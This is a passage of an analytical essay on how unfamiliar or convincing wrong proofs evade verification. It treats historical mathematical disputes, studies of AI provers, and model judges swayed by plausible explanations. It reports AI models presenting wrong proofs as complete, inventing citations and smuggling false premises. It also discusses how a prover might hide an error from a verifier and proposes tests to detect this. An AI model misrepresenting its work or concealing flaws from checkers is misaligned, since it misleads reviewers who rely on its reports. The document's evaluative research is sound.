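Heegner was a private scholar in Berlin who worked on radio engineering as well as mathematics. In 1952 he published a solution to a problem that went back to Gauss. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in number systems that include the square root of a negative number. With √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. Mathematicians knew of nine systems of this type in which factorisation is unique. Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot had shown in 1934 that there could be at most one more, and Heegner claimed that there were no others.

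Few number theorists believed Heegner's proof. He relied on methods from Heinrich Weber's algebra textbook, then more than forty years old, which few of his contemporaries knew well. Readers also thought the proof depended on a claim that Weber had never properly established. Heegner died in 1965. In 1966 and 1967, Alan Baker and Harold Stark produced proofs that other mathematicians accepted. Stark went back to Heegner's paper and showed in 1969 that the supposed gap was easy to fill, and others who re-examined the proof found it essentially sound.

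Heegner's proof was wrongly rejected for about fifteen years. He had little reputation to draw on, and his methods were unfamiliar because they were old. A lower threshold would have let his proof through, but it would equally have let through a proof by an outsider whose citation of Weber concealed a real error. Telling the two apart required examining the doubtful step, and when competent people did so, Heegner's proof passed at the ordinary standard.

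Nobody seems to have asked Heegner to justify that step while he was alive. Readers stopped reading because they suspected a gap, and a verifier that does this will make the same mistake even if it allows unfamiliar methods.

### Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem

In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Voevodsky published a theorem about homotopy types, which record the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. They claimed that a certain algebraic structure, in which the rules for combining paths hold exactly, can represent every homotopy type. In 1998 Carlos Simpson circulated an argument that the theorem was false and that even the ordinary sphere was a counterexample.

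The two authors had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky recalled in a 2014 lecture that he remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013. He said the error lasted because Simpson had not identified the mistake in the original proof, so his counterexample might have been wrong instead, and because both authors had strong reputations by then. Other mathematicians avoided using the theorem, but nobody came forward to challenge the two authors.

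Reputation probably protected the theorem more than unfamiliarity did. The subject was obscure to most mathematicians, but specialists could read both papers, and enough of them doubted the theorem that they stopped relying on it. However, they had no reason to settle the matter publicly.

The demand to explain one disputed step worked against Simpson, the critic. A counterexample refutes a theorem whether or not anyone can find the mistake in its proof, yet the theorem kept its standing partly because he had not found it. Barnes and Christiano describe this weakness in debate. If critics must find the faulty line before a doubt counts, a wrong argument is harder to refute when it is long and hard to read. It would have been better to ask the authors to work through the sphere example and show where Simpson's reasoning failed.

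Voevodsky's mistake was plainly honest, since he later publicised it and devoted much of his later career to computer-checked proof. The case still shows that an error in a difficult framework can persist for years after someone has produced good evidence against the result.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, d is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, which is smaller than c. The conjecture is that for any ε greater than 0, only finitely many such triples have c larger than d^(1+ε). In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, an established mathematician at Kyoto University, released four papers in which he claimed to derive the conjecture from a new theory called inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT).

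Mochizuki's papers baffled even the experts closest to his field. Ivan Fesenko, who became one of his most vocal defenders, told Scientific American for *Math Mystery* that he found them impossible to understand at first. Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* describes pages of cryptic definitions followed by terse proofs that the result follows from the definitions. In Scientific American's *Bizarre Proof to Torment Mathematicians for Years to Come*, Vesselin Dimitrov said he could follow many of the arguments to some extent but did not understand the overall strategy. The number theorist Kiran Kedlaya said in the same article that the more he studied the proof, the longer he expected a consensus to take.

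Most mathematicians withheld judgement, which a simple verifier cannot do because it can only accept or reject. Mochizuki's reputation and the importance of the problem earned the papers years of attention that an unknown author would not have received. Three months after their release, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that the community owed Mochizuki at most its attention. She wrote that someone who claims a proof is responsible for convincing others, who have no duty to understand it.

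The dispute became much more definite in March 2018, when Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the theory with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded that the proof failed at one step in the third paper, where Mochizuki infers Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11.

#### The disputed step

Mochizuki's theory joins copies of ordinary arithmetic in a way that preserves only part of their structure. Project LANA (2026), a group of somewhat more than ten people trying to verify the theory with Lean, offers a toy example that compares the whole numbers with the polynomials whose coefficients are 0, 1 or 2, with arithmetic modulo 3. In both systems every non-zero element is a product of primes, up to sign, and there are infinitely many primes. One can therefore pair the primes of one system with those of the other in a way that preserves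 multiplication but not addition. A fact about one system that follows from multiplication alone also holds in the other, but a fact that uses addition may not. The group warns that the example lacks many important features of the real theory.

Corollary 3.12 is an inequality between two numbers,

−|log(q)| ≤ −|log(Θ)|

Mochizuki calculates the left-hand number directly. He then claims that a long construction, which he calls the multiradial algorithm, amounts to a second way of calculating the same number, though it allows a range of values. If he is right, the direct value must be in that range. No value in the range is larger than the right-hand number, so the inequality follows. The question is whether the two procedures calculate the same number.

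Scholze and Stix reduced the comparison to a diagram of six copies of the real number line. Two routes through the diagram should agree, but they differ by a factor equal to the average of the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on up to some limit. Correcting for that factor makes the inequality too weak to prove the conjecture, and Scholze and Stix thought that no small change could save the strategy. Mochizuki replied that they had equated objects that his theory has to keep distinct.

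A critic of an argument written in an unfamiliar framework has to restate it in terms that other people understand, so the author can answer almost any criticism by saying that the restatement left out something essential. Sometimes the author is right, but outsiders can't tell when without learning the framework.

#### Publication without agreement

A journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. Peter Woit, who blogs about mathematics and physics at Columbia University, pointed out in *Latest on abc* that Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor. Scholze said that his judgement had not changed, and Kedlaya saw little change in the community's opinion since 2018. Mochizuki then issued a 65-page response to his critics, which Woit quotes in *ABC is Still a Conjecture*. In it, Mochizuki attributes their objections to "meaningless, superficial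 misunderstandings" and never mentions Scholze or Stix by name. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential defect in the theory, which again left critics to find the error.

Joshi (2025) takes a middle position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, arguing that the theory exists but that Mochizuki's papers lack a way to exhibit the many distinct arithmetic structures it needs, and he offers his own work as the missing foundation. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field regards the conjecture as open and the theory as flawed, and that hardly any expert still wants to comment. So a strange proof of a famous conjecture does attract scrutiny, but the people able to scrutinize it eventually move on.

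#### The position in 2026

Project LANA's members returned to the disputed step in intensive meetings from February 2025. The members include Hoshi, who works at Mochizuki's institute, and Kedlaya, who had spent years trying to verify the proof. A year later they had narrowed the difficulty to one equation, which requires the direct construction to agree with the one from the multiradial algorithm for some suitable choice of data. They believe that this equation would imply Corollary 3.12, and with it the abc conjecture, but they have not proved the equation.

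Their July 2026 report doesn't fully support either side. They agree with Scholze and Stix, as does Mochizuki, that the two routes through the diagram differ. But on their reading, his argument never uses that diagram, because it compares two quantities on the same side of the join. The equation they need is, in their words, "not manifestly false". Many members, though not all, think the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalise. So Mochizuki could be right that his critics misread him and still have left the crucial step unproved.

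A technical term can obscure a missing step. Mochizuki describes certain objects as "linked" by an isomorphism, a correspondence that preserves their structure. Project LANA observes that any two objects of this kind are isomorphic, so calling them linked adds no information, and the term needs a more precise definition. The word "generated" caused trouble in the disguised last-digit proof because it had two meanings, whereas the only meaning the group could find for "linked" was too weak to support the argument. Nothing suggests that Mochizuki chose the word to mislead.

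Mochizuki himself attributes the dispute to a failure of communication. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), he calls the logic of the disputed part simple and describes a vicious circle in which mathematicians won't study the papers until a transparent summary gives them confidence, but can't properly understand the logic without studying the papers. He hopes that Lean will break the circle, and reports that his group has written a skeleton of the disputed part, which is not yet ready for release. Project LANA regards the code its members have seen as a useful step that still contains many black boxes.

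*"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (ZEN University, 2026) reports that, when the group presented its findings, it was suspending judgement on whether anyone has proved the abc conjecture. The remaining difficulty might be a real gap or a lack of understanding among the members. In *Various and Sundry*, Woit reads the findings more harshly, as confirming a precise gap at the point where Scholze and Stix had claimed a problem. Project LANA's objection concerns the same point but is different and weaker, since the project makes no claim about whether the gap can be repaired.

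The case shows how long unfamiliarity can delay a verdict. A detailed public objection to one step took nearly six years to appear, and a version of that step that both sides could discuss in code took another eight. The case doesn't show a wrong argument winning acceptance through unfamiliarity, because most experts never accepted the argument and whether it is wrong remains unsettled. Asking for an explanation of the disputed step produced more progress than general arguments about the theory's originality or the author's standing, but it required people willing to learn the framework, and few verifiers could do that for every submission.

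### Deliberate use by an AI system

The argument currently rests on reasoning and human cases, not on a documented case of an AI system deliberately using novelty to hide an error. The impenetrable papers that mathematicians complained about in 2026 don't establish such a case, because a proof can be hard to read when the problem is hard or when nobody rewarded the system for writing clearly. The mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code is not evidence of concealment either, especially if both contain valid proofs.

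Researchers could test for the drift without knowing the prover's intentions. They could train or select otherwise identical provers against two verifiers, one of which lowers its threshold for unfamiliar arguments, and compare the wrong proofs that result. If these became less familiar only under the lenient verifier, selection would have favoured unfamiliarity because of the lower threshold. To show deliberate use, researchers would also need evidence that the prover knew about the error and chose the presentation because of it. For instance, the prover might identify the false step in its working notes and then plan to restate it in terms the verifier would not recognise. If the prover identified the flaw when asked in another setting, that would be weaker evidence, because it might have missed the error while writing the proof.

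## How often AI systems write convincing wrong proofs

Selection can favour convincing wrong proofs only if provers write them. The number accepted depends on three rates: how often a prover's attempt is wrong (w), how often the prover admits failure when it is wrong (d), and how often a checker misses the error in a wrong proof presented as complete (h). The share of all attempts that are falsely accepted is w(1 − d)h. Most benchmarks measure w. There is much less evidence on d and h, and a model's w can fall while the other two stay the same or get worse.

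### Olympiad problems in 2025

By early 2025, language models were scoring about as well as top human competitors in contests that require only a numerical answer. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested in *Proof or Bluff?* whether models could also write proofs. They gave eleven models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), with four attempts at each, and experts marked every solution out of 7. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven averaged 2 points or fewer.

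The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. In two notable exceptions, both on the same problem, OpenAI's o3 conceded that it could not give a rigorous solution. The test gave the models little reason to concede. The prompt asked for a thorough proof and did not mention that they could decline, and the marking scheme gave points for partial progress without deducting any for a confident wrong answer.

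Some models filled gaps in their proofs with invented references. One problem concerns cupcakes arranged in a circle and n people who value them differently. Each person can cut the circle into n runs of neighbouring cupcakes, each worth at least 1 to that person. The task is to show that the cupcakes can be shared so that everyone receives at least 1 by their own valuation. Gemini 2.5 Pro quoted a "Fair Partition Lemma" and attributed it to papers that do not appear to exist. The lemma restates the problem but drops the condition that the cupcakes in each group are neighbours, which makes it false for three or more people, as researchers in fair division have known since 2014.

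Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. Thirteen judges with olympiad backgrounds marked 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 competition problems, and found 43% of them correct. That percentage is a poor guide to how models perform in general, because the researchers picked competitions on which they expected about half the proofs to be right. The rate at which models admitted failure is more informative. They said that they could not solve the problem in 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions, or under 7%. All but five of those admissions came from o3, and even o3 was more likely to write a wrong proof than to admit failure.

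Candid models were not necessarily more reliable. On a set of problems with numerical answers, o3 found the right answer about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 59.5% of its answers came with a correct proof. A checker who knows that the answer is right may be less inclined to look for mistakes in the proof.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested whether models would try to prove false statements, whereas the tests above used true statements, for which a correct proof existed. Problems from 2025 competitions were turned into plausible false statements by a language model and reviewed by an expert, and models were then asked to prove them. GPT-5 did best, but it still accepted the false statement and tried to prove it 29% of the time, according to a model judge.

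Models have improved a great deal since then. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) credits Claude Fable 5 with complete solutions to all six problems, though the researchers graded the solutions themselves. The scores and admission rates from 2025 are now out of date, but nobody has published newer admission rates on the same scale.

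### The fatal step in one olympiad proof

Petrov and colleagues printed part of a wrong proof by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a non-zero constant term. Suppose that for some k smaller than n, every degree-k divisor of P with real coefficients has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that P has a non-real root.

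Claude argued by contradiction. It assumed that all the roots are real, fixed k − 1 of them, and looked for one more such that the product of the k factors has no zero coefficient. At least two roots remained to choose from. If two choices made the same coefficient zero, subtracting one equation from the other would force a coefficient of the product of the k − 1 fixed factors to be zero, from which Claude derived a contradiction. It concluded that some choice leaves every coefficient non-zero.

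The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two choices can fail at different coefficients. Take a polynomial with roots 3, 6, −9 and −2, let k be 3, and fix the roots 3 and 6. The two ways to add a third root are

- (x − 3)(x − 6)(x + 9) = x³ − 63x + 162, which has no x² term
- (x − 3)(x − 6)(x + 2) = x³ − 7x² + 36, which has no x term

Both choices fail, and Claude's argument doesn't rule out either one. This example doesn't contradict the theorem, because (x − 3)(x + 9)(x + 2) = x³ + 8x² − 15x − 54 has no zero coefficient. A proof therefore has to choose the fixed roots more carefully.

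The repair uses Claude's own subtraction. Leaving out each of k + 1 roots in turn gives k + 1 divisors of degree k. The first and last coefficients of each divisor are non-zero, so its zero coefficient must be in one of the k − 1 positions between them. There are more divisors than positions, so two of them have a zero coefficient in the same position. Subtracting one from the other then shows that their shared factor has two neighbouring coefficients equal to zero, which is impossible for a polynomial with distinct, non-zero real roots.

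This error is fairly easy to miss because the equations are correct, the technique is right, and the theorem is true. The step also works for k = 2, because only one middle coefficient could be zero, so a reader who tests the smallest interesting case will find nothing wrong. A lenient judge could easily describe the proof as correct but short of detail, but adding detail would not fix it because the missing step is false.

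### First Proof: what the laboratories claimed and what experts found

Olympiad problems have known solutions and experienced markers, but a research lemma may have only a handful of qualified readers. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a test closer to research, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They published ten questions that had arisen in their own work, and anyone could try them during the short time the answers stayed encrypted.

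Howlett (2026) reported in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the team's own trials with public models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, two of which were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two turned out to exist already. Howlett described most of the outside submissions as "very convincing nonsense". Almost as soon as the answers came out, experts began to question several submissions that had at first looked credible.

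OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company put the number at five or more and acknowledged that its proof of Problem 2 was wrong. OpenAI's researchers had sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, had asked for clearer versions after experts commented, and for some problems had chosen the best of a few attempts by hand. The wrong proof had convinced people with strong mathematical backgrounds who were choosing what to submit, and they changed their minds only after the official commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians.

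Google DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, appeared to solve six of ten problems, although experts disagreed about one, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. With a second company's results included, AI had at least partially solved as many as eight. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the models had also produced thousands of pages of garbage. According to the same article, models cite published results as if they were stronger than they are, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

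Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said the round had taught them how difficult checking could be. He described the reaction to the errors as "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake". Because people who can use advanced definitions correctly seldom get elementary points wrong, a referee can normally skim some steps safely. That inference is much weaker for a language model, so the referee has to check those steps too.

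#### The second round

The organisers ran the second round themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that universities had built on public models. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system wrote them, with two or three referees per solution. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with six or seven of the ten.

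Several of the good solutions took a different route from the human one. On Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed equation, one system's new approach impressed the referees, who passed it at the ordinary standard. This is some evidence that competent readers can accept an unfamiliar argument without lowering their standard, at least when they are paid to read it closely.

The editors' summaries also give a rough idea of how often systems admit failure. On the first four problems, the editors rejected nine of sixteen submissions. Two of the nine included plain statements that they were incomplete, and a third contained signs that the model had noticed an error. But one of the two admissions came from Princeton's system, Momus, whose developers reported that a technical fault had corrupted some runs and caused the surrounding software to insert disclaimers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was instructed not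 to return until it had a complete proof. A model that follows this instruction literally can never report failure, so the lack of an admission is little evidence of what it would have said if asked.

#### The third round

In October 2026 the organisers changed the scoring. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong solution could now score below zero on correctness, while a blank or an acknowledged partial result scored zero. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and the prover thinks its proof is correct with probability q. Submitting is then worthwhile only if

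q > L / (1 + L)

If there is no penalty for a wrong proof, the prover should submit any proof that has some chance of being right, but if the penalty is L = 1, the largest possible loss on the organisers' scale, it should submit only proofs that it estimates are more likely right than wrong.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives results for five systems. In the second round, ProofCouncil, from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, got nine problems right, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege (built on Claude Opus 5.5) three and Humanize none. Siege declined to submit proofs for five problems, which saved the referees from reading up to five wrong proofs. No similar rate of abstention appears in the 2025 studies.

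Two of Siege's five submissions still scored below the threshold for correctness, while GPT-6 Astra could have had at most three failures in ten. The comparison is rough with so few problems, but declining the hardest ones did not make Siege's remaining proofs more trustworthy than the stronger system's. A penalty for wrong proofs helps only when the prover can detect that its proof may be wrong.

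### The forms that errors take

The mathematicians behind the first round of First Proof wrote comments on how the models had failed at each question. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted those failures into four kinds:

| Failure | What the model does | Example from the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Attributes a result to a paper or lemma that does not contain it or does not exist | Lemmas that do not exist in a well-known topology paper |
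| Smuggled premise | States a substantial claim as background knowledge, without proof or reference | A false claim about a measure in quantum field theory |
| Changed problem | Solves an easier problem and presents it as the one set | Simpler polynomials in place of the ones specified |
| Missing compatibility | Carries out each local step but never shows that the steps fit together | Smoothing a surface near each corner without checking the overlaps |

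The quantum field theory example is the clearest case of a proof that relies on an unjustified premise. The question asks whether, under a certain way of assigning probabilities to random fields in three dimensions, shifting the fields preserves which events have probability zero. It does not. Gemini 2.5 Flash asserted that the events with probability zero are the same as in a much simpler, well-understood model, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". Its deduction from this claim was valid, but the claim is false in three dimensions and led to the wrong answer. The question is hard because the claim fails there.

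Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then looked for the first two kinds of error in eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of the questions. All eight proofs were wrong or incomplete. They confirmed 16 of the 22 citations automatically and found no definite fabrication among the other six. But by their own reading, every proof depended on at least one smuggled premise. A tool that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asked a language model about each one caught the problem in only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, Gemini had applied a real theorem or formula where its conditions do not hold, without using any such phrase.

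Eight proofs are a very small sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was much weaker than the models that First Proof tested, so the balance between invented citations and smuggled premises could be quite different in a stronger model. The second round suggests that stronger systems still make the same kinds of error. In its answer to Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem and deduced the result in a few lines. It attributed the theorem to a proposition in an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such statement. On the same problem, the UCLA system proved a weaker theorem than the one posed.

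A subtler example comes from Problem 3, which is about when a weighted sum of biased coin tosses reaches its average often enough. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a comparison lemma that it credited to the literature, but the cited sources do not contain it. The referees noted that the lemma would imply a form of an open conjecture. Somebody who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the lemma would have found no error.

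A lenient checker is especially likely to miss these errors, because they occur where informal proofs can legitimately omit details. Referees in the second round repeatedly found that the AI solutions explained routine parts in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps. A reader who checks only a few passages of such a proof will probably pick careful ones. Nothing in these studies shows that the models wrote this way to deceive.

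### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later the company withdrew three of them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. One had a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two relied on the construction affected by the error. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses.

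It is unclear who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a Scientific American report that the withdrawal came after experts detected a significant error. Both could be true if an outside reader's message prompted the audit or if two people found the error separately. On either account, OpenAI released the manuscripts and learned within a day that a central argument in one of them failed.

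The three withdrawals are about 0.4% of the manuscripts, and the withdrawals and revisions together are about 2.4%. These figures reflect only errors found within a day, and some of the revisions just clarified the text or updated a reference, so neither figure estimates how many manuscripts were wrong. In late November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals, and cited a report from The Conversation that OpenAI had corrected other manuscripts whose faults invalidated their conclusions.

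A Lean formalisation would rule out a sign error in the formal version of a proof. Infobae's November article reports that about 42% of the main results were formalised. Fakti.bg, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a company representative said OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. The two figures may measure different things, but both imply that a large part of the collection rests on informal proofs. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the unformalised part.

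Independent checking has started slowly. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, number theory, and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him and that one of those seven had a formal verification. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results. With hundreds of manuscripts and few specialists for each, the number of known errors may depend more on how many people read the manuscripts than on how many errors they contain.

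OpenAI warned that unformalised results could contain errors, and it called the manuscripts raw research data. This was more candid than presenting them all as finished theorems, but it was not an admission of failure in the sense of d. A single warning covering several hundred manuscripts does not help a reader decide which ones to doubt. Model output that flagged a particular sign or lemma as uncertain would have been far more useful.

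Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. With repeated attempts, more wrong proofs can get past OpenAI's checks, so the reliability of the released proofs depends on how many wrong ones the checks had to stop. A list of failures would not settle how reliable the released proofs are, but it would show how selective the process was.

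### How hard the errors are to see

Nobody has directly measured how often referees miss errors in research proofs, because the missed errors are unknown. The Open Proof Corpus allows a rough estimate for competition problems. Two judges independently marked about 10% of its proofs and disagreed on 9.6% of those. Dekoninck and colleagues infer that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, and report that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error.

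The miss rate on wrong proofs is higher than 5%. Suppose every disagreement came from one judge missing a real error, 57% of the proofs were wrong, and the judges missed errors independently. Then

2 × 0.57 × h(1 − h) = 0.096

which gives h of about 9%. The true figure is probably higher. Some errors are hard for everybody, and when both judges miss one, they agree and the proof goes down as correct. For most of the project, the judges also had summaries from a language model that pointed out possible problems, and they said that this helped them to detect errors.

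Combining this with a w of 57% and a d of 7% gives about 5 wrong proofs per 100 attempts that the prover presented as complete and a single experienced judge accepted. Suppose a better model cut w to 19% but admitted failure as often as before. If its errors were as easy to see as before, the figure would fall below 2. If they were three times as likely to be missed, it would be about 5 again. Correct proofs would rise from 43 to 81 per 100 attempts in either case, so accepted proofs would be more reliable overall, but in the second case readers would meet as many convincing wrong proofs as before.

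Some errors by strong systems are easy for an expert to see. One rejected answer in the second round of First Proof stated two false inequalities on its first page. A referee refuted both by enlarging the shapes in the problem by a factor c, which makes one side of each inequality grow as c⁴ and the other as c⁵. All three referees who read ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 4 spotted the invented theorem in it. But the organisers had recruited specialists as referees, and the problem's author, whose paper the model had misquoted, could suggest whom to recruit.

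The remaining errors may become harder to see, because many systems now check their own drafts and discard those in which they find a fault, which removes the obvious errors first. The Nemotron system at the 2026 IMO used a panel of model judges to choose its final proofs. Four of the six earned full marks, but the other two earned only 2 of a possible 14 points between them. The panel may have judged those two only the best available, but the system's own checks gave no warning that the official graders would award them so few points.

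## How model judges respond to plausible wrong reasoning

A model judge like those on the Nemotron panel may pass a wrong proof because it is poor at telling wrong proofs from correct ones, or because a good explanation has lowered its threshold for accepting a proof. A more capable judge should detect more errors, but explanations could still lower its threshold.

### The same answer with different explanations

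Cai and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping each answer fixed and changing only the explanation. Their benchmark, JUPE, contains questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that can lead models to describe things that aren't there. A judge is given the image, the question, a proposed answer and usually a short explanation, but not the correct answer. It rates the proposed answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct, and the first two ratings count as rejections.

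GPT-5.4 mini answered the 180 questions in the main set, getting 96 wrong and 84 right, and also wrote the explanations. It wrote the plain explanations when asked why the answer was right, and the reasoning traces while working the answer out. The persuasive explanations use 41 known persuasion techniques. The two controls are an empty explanation, made up of general phrases that would suit any picture, and a borrowed one, which is a reasoning trace for a different question in the same field. The table shows averages over 14 judges from five model families, with changes measured from the condition without an explanation.

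| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in threshold c | Change in discrimination d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Borrowed | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

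Judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 points less often when given a plain explanation, and 12.5 points less often when given a persuasive one. Their rejection of correct answers fell almost as much, so they had mainly become more willing to accept answers. The evidence that they could still tell correct answers from wrong ones equally well is weaker. For plain explanations, the 95% interval for the change in d′, which measures this ability, runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest change in either direction is possible.

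Most of this effect doesn't show up in overall accuracy. With a plain explanation, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and 9 more of the 84 correct ones, so its accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to about 56.6%. If nine in ten of the answers had been wrong, the same changes in acceptance rates would have cut accuracy from about 46% to 35%. Anyone who tests a judge on a balanced set and then uses it on mostly wrong submissions could easily miss the problem.

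The judges performed poorly even without explanations. They accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and their calculated d′ averaged only about 0.6. Cai and colleagues ran the commercial models at their lowest reasoning settings, and the average judge could answer only 52% of the questions itself. Relying on an explanation is reasonable when a judge can't answer the question itself.

Ignorance doesn't explain the whole effect, however. On 70 easier questions, the judges answered 93% correctly when asked directly, and they rejected 84% of the deliberately wrong answers when no explanation was given. With persuasive explanations, they rejected 77%, and 11 of the 14 judges rejected fewer than before. On the main set, when a judge had called a wrong answer definitely incorrect, a plausible explanation led it to accept that same answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for an empty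 explanation.

### Relevant support matters more than rhetoric

Hwang and colleagues had reported in 2025 that persuasive language in mathematics answers can raise the scores that model judges give to wrong solutions. The JUPE results suggest that the persuasive language may be unnecessary. Cai and colleagues had three models rate how much rhetoric each explanation contained beyond describing the evidence. The models rated the persuasive explanations as more rhetorical than the plain ones, but across the 41 techniques the amount of rhetoric did not correlate with the drop in rejections.

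Explanations lowered the judges' threshold for accepting an answer when they supported that particular answer. The empty explanations, which were written in formal prose and had the highest estimated reading level of any condition, made judges slightly stricter. In a further test on photographs, the researchers drew a red box around the object that the answer named. The box showed where the object was but gave no evidence that it was the right object. Judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with a plain explanation, and 50.3% once the box was added.

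These controls complicate the first premise of the argument about unfamiliarity, that a verifier judges an argument it can't follow partly by its fluency, structure and confidence. If the same holds for proofs as for pictures, fluency wouldn't help a proof that the judge can't connect to the theorem. Such a proof might even do worse, since the borrowed explanations made all 14 judges stricter and led them to reject more than half of the correct answers. But a borrowed explanation is visibly about something else, whereas a wrong proof in an unfamiliar framework will normally claim to be about the theorem. An unfamiliar proof is probably more dangerous if it has enough recognisable, relevant steps for the judge to assume that the rest also fits.

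### The two judges that resisted

Only two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with every kind of plausible explanation than with no explanation. They seem to have done so for different reasons.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with a plausible one. Its threshold rose by about 0.1 whether the explanation was plain, persuasive or empty, so the content made almost no difference. Its discrimination without explanations, calculated from the formulas, was about 1.6, the best of the 14 judges. Good discrimination doesn't guarantee resistance to plausible explanations, however. Gemini 3 Flash ranked second, at about 1.3, but rejected 8 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers when given them.

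GPT-5.6 Luna started with almost no ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. It got better at this when the question came with any text that looked like an explanation, even one with no content, while its threshold for accepting an answer hardly changed. Cai and colleagues found the usual effect in Luna on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, so its resistance may be specific to the main set.

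Instructions helped some judges reject wrong answers. In a test of ten judges shown persuasive explanations, adding one sentence that told them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 25% on average, in relative terms. Telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. The conservative instruction raised one judge's rate by 22.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 1 point, so a developer would have to test it on the judge they plan to use.

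### What may not carry over to proofs

JUPE counts a correct answer as correct even when its explanation is faulty, so it measures whether an explanation distracts the judge from the answer. A proof judge has to evaluate the explanation itself, because a faulty argument for a true theorem, such as the last-digit argument, is a wrong proof.

Proof judges could be less vulnerable than judges of picture questions. The explanation for a picture question is short, and the decisive evidence is outside it. A written proof contains the steps the judge needs to test, so a longer argument might expose more errors and help the judge tell correct proofs from incorrect ones. Judges with higher reasoning settings would presumably also make better use of the extra text, although explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when Cai and colleagues asked judges to reason before giving a verdict.

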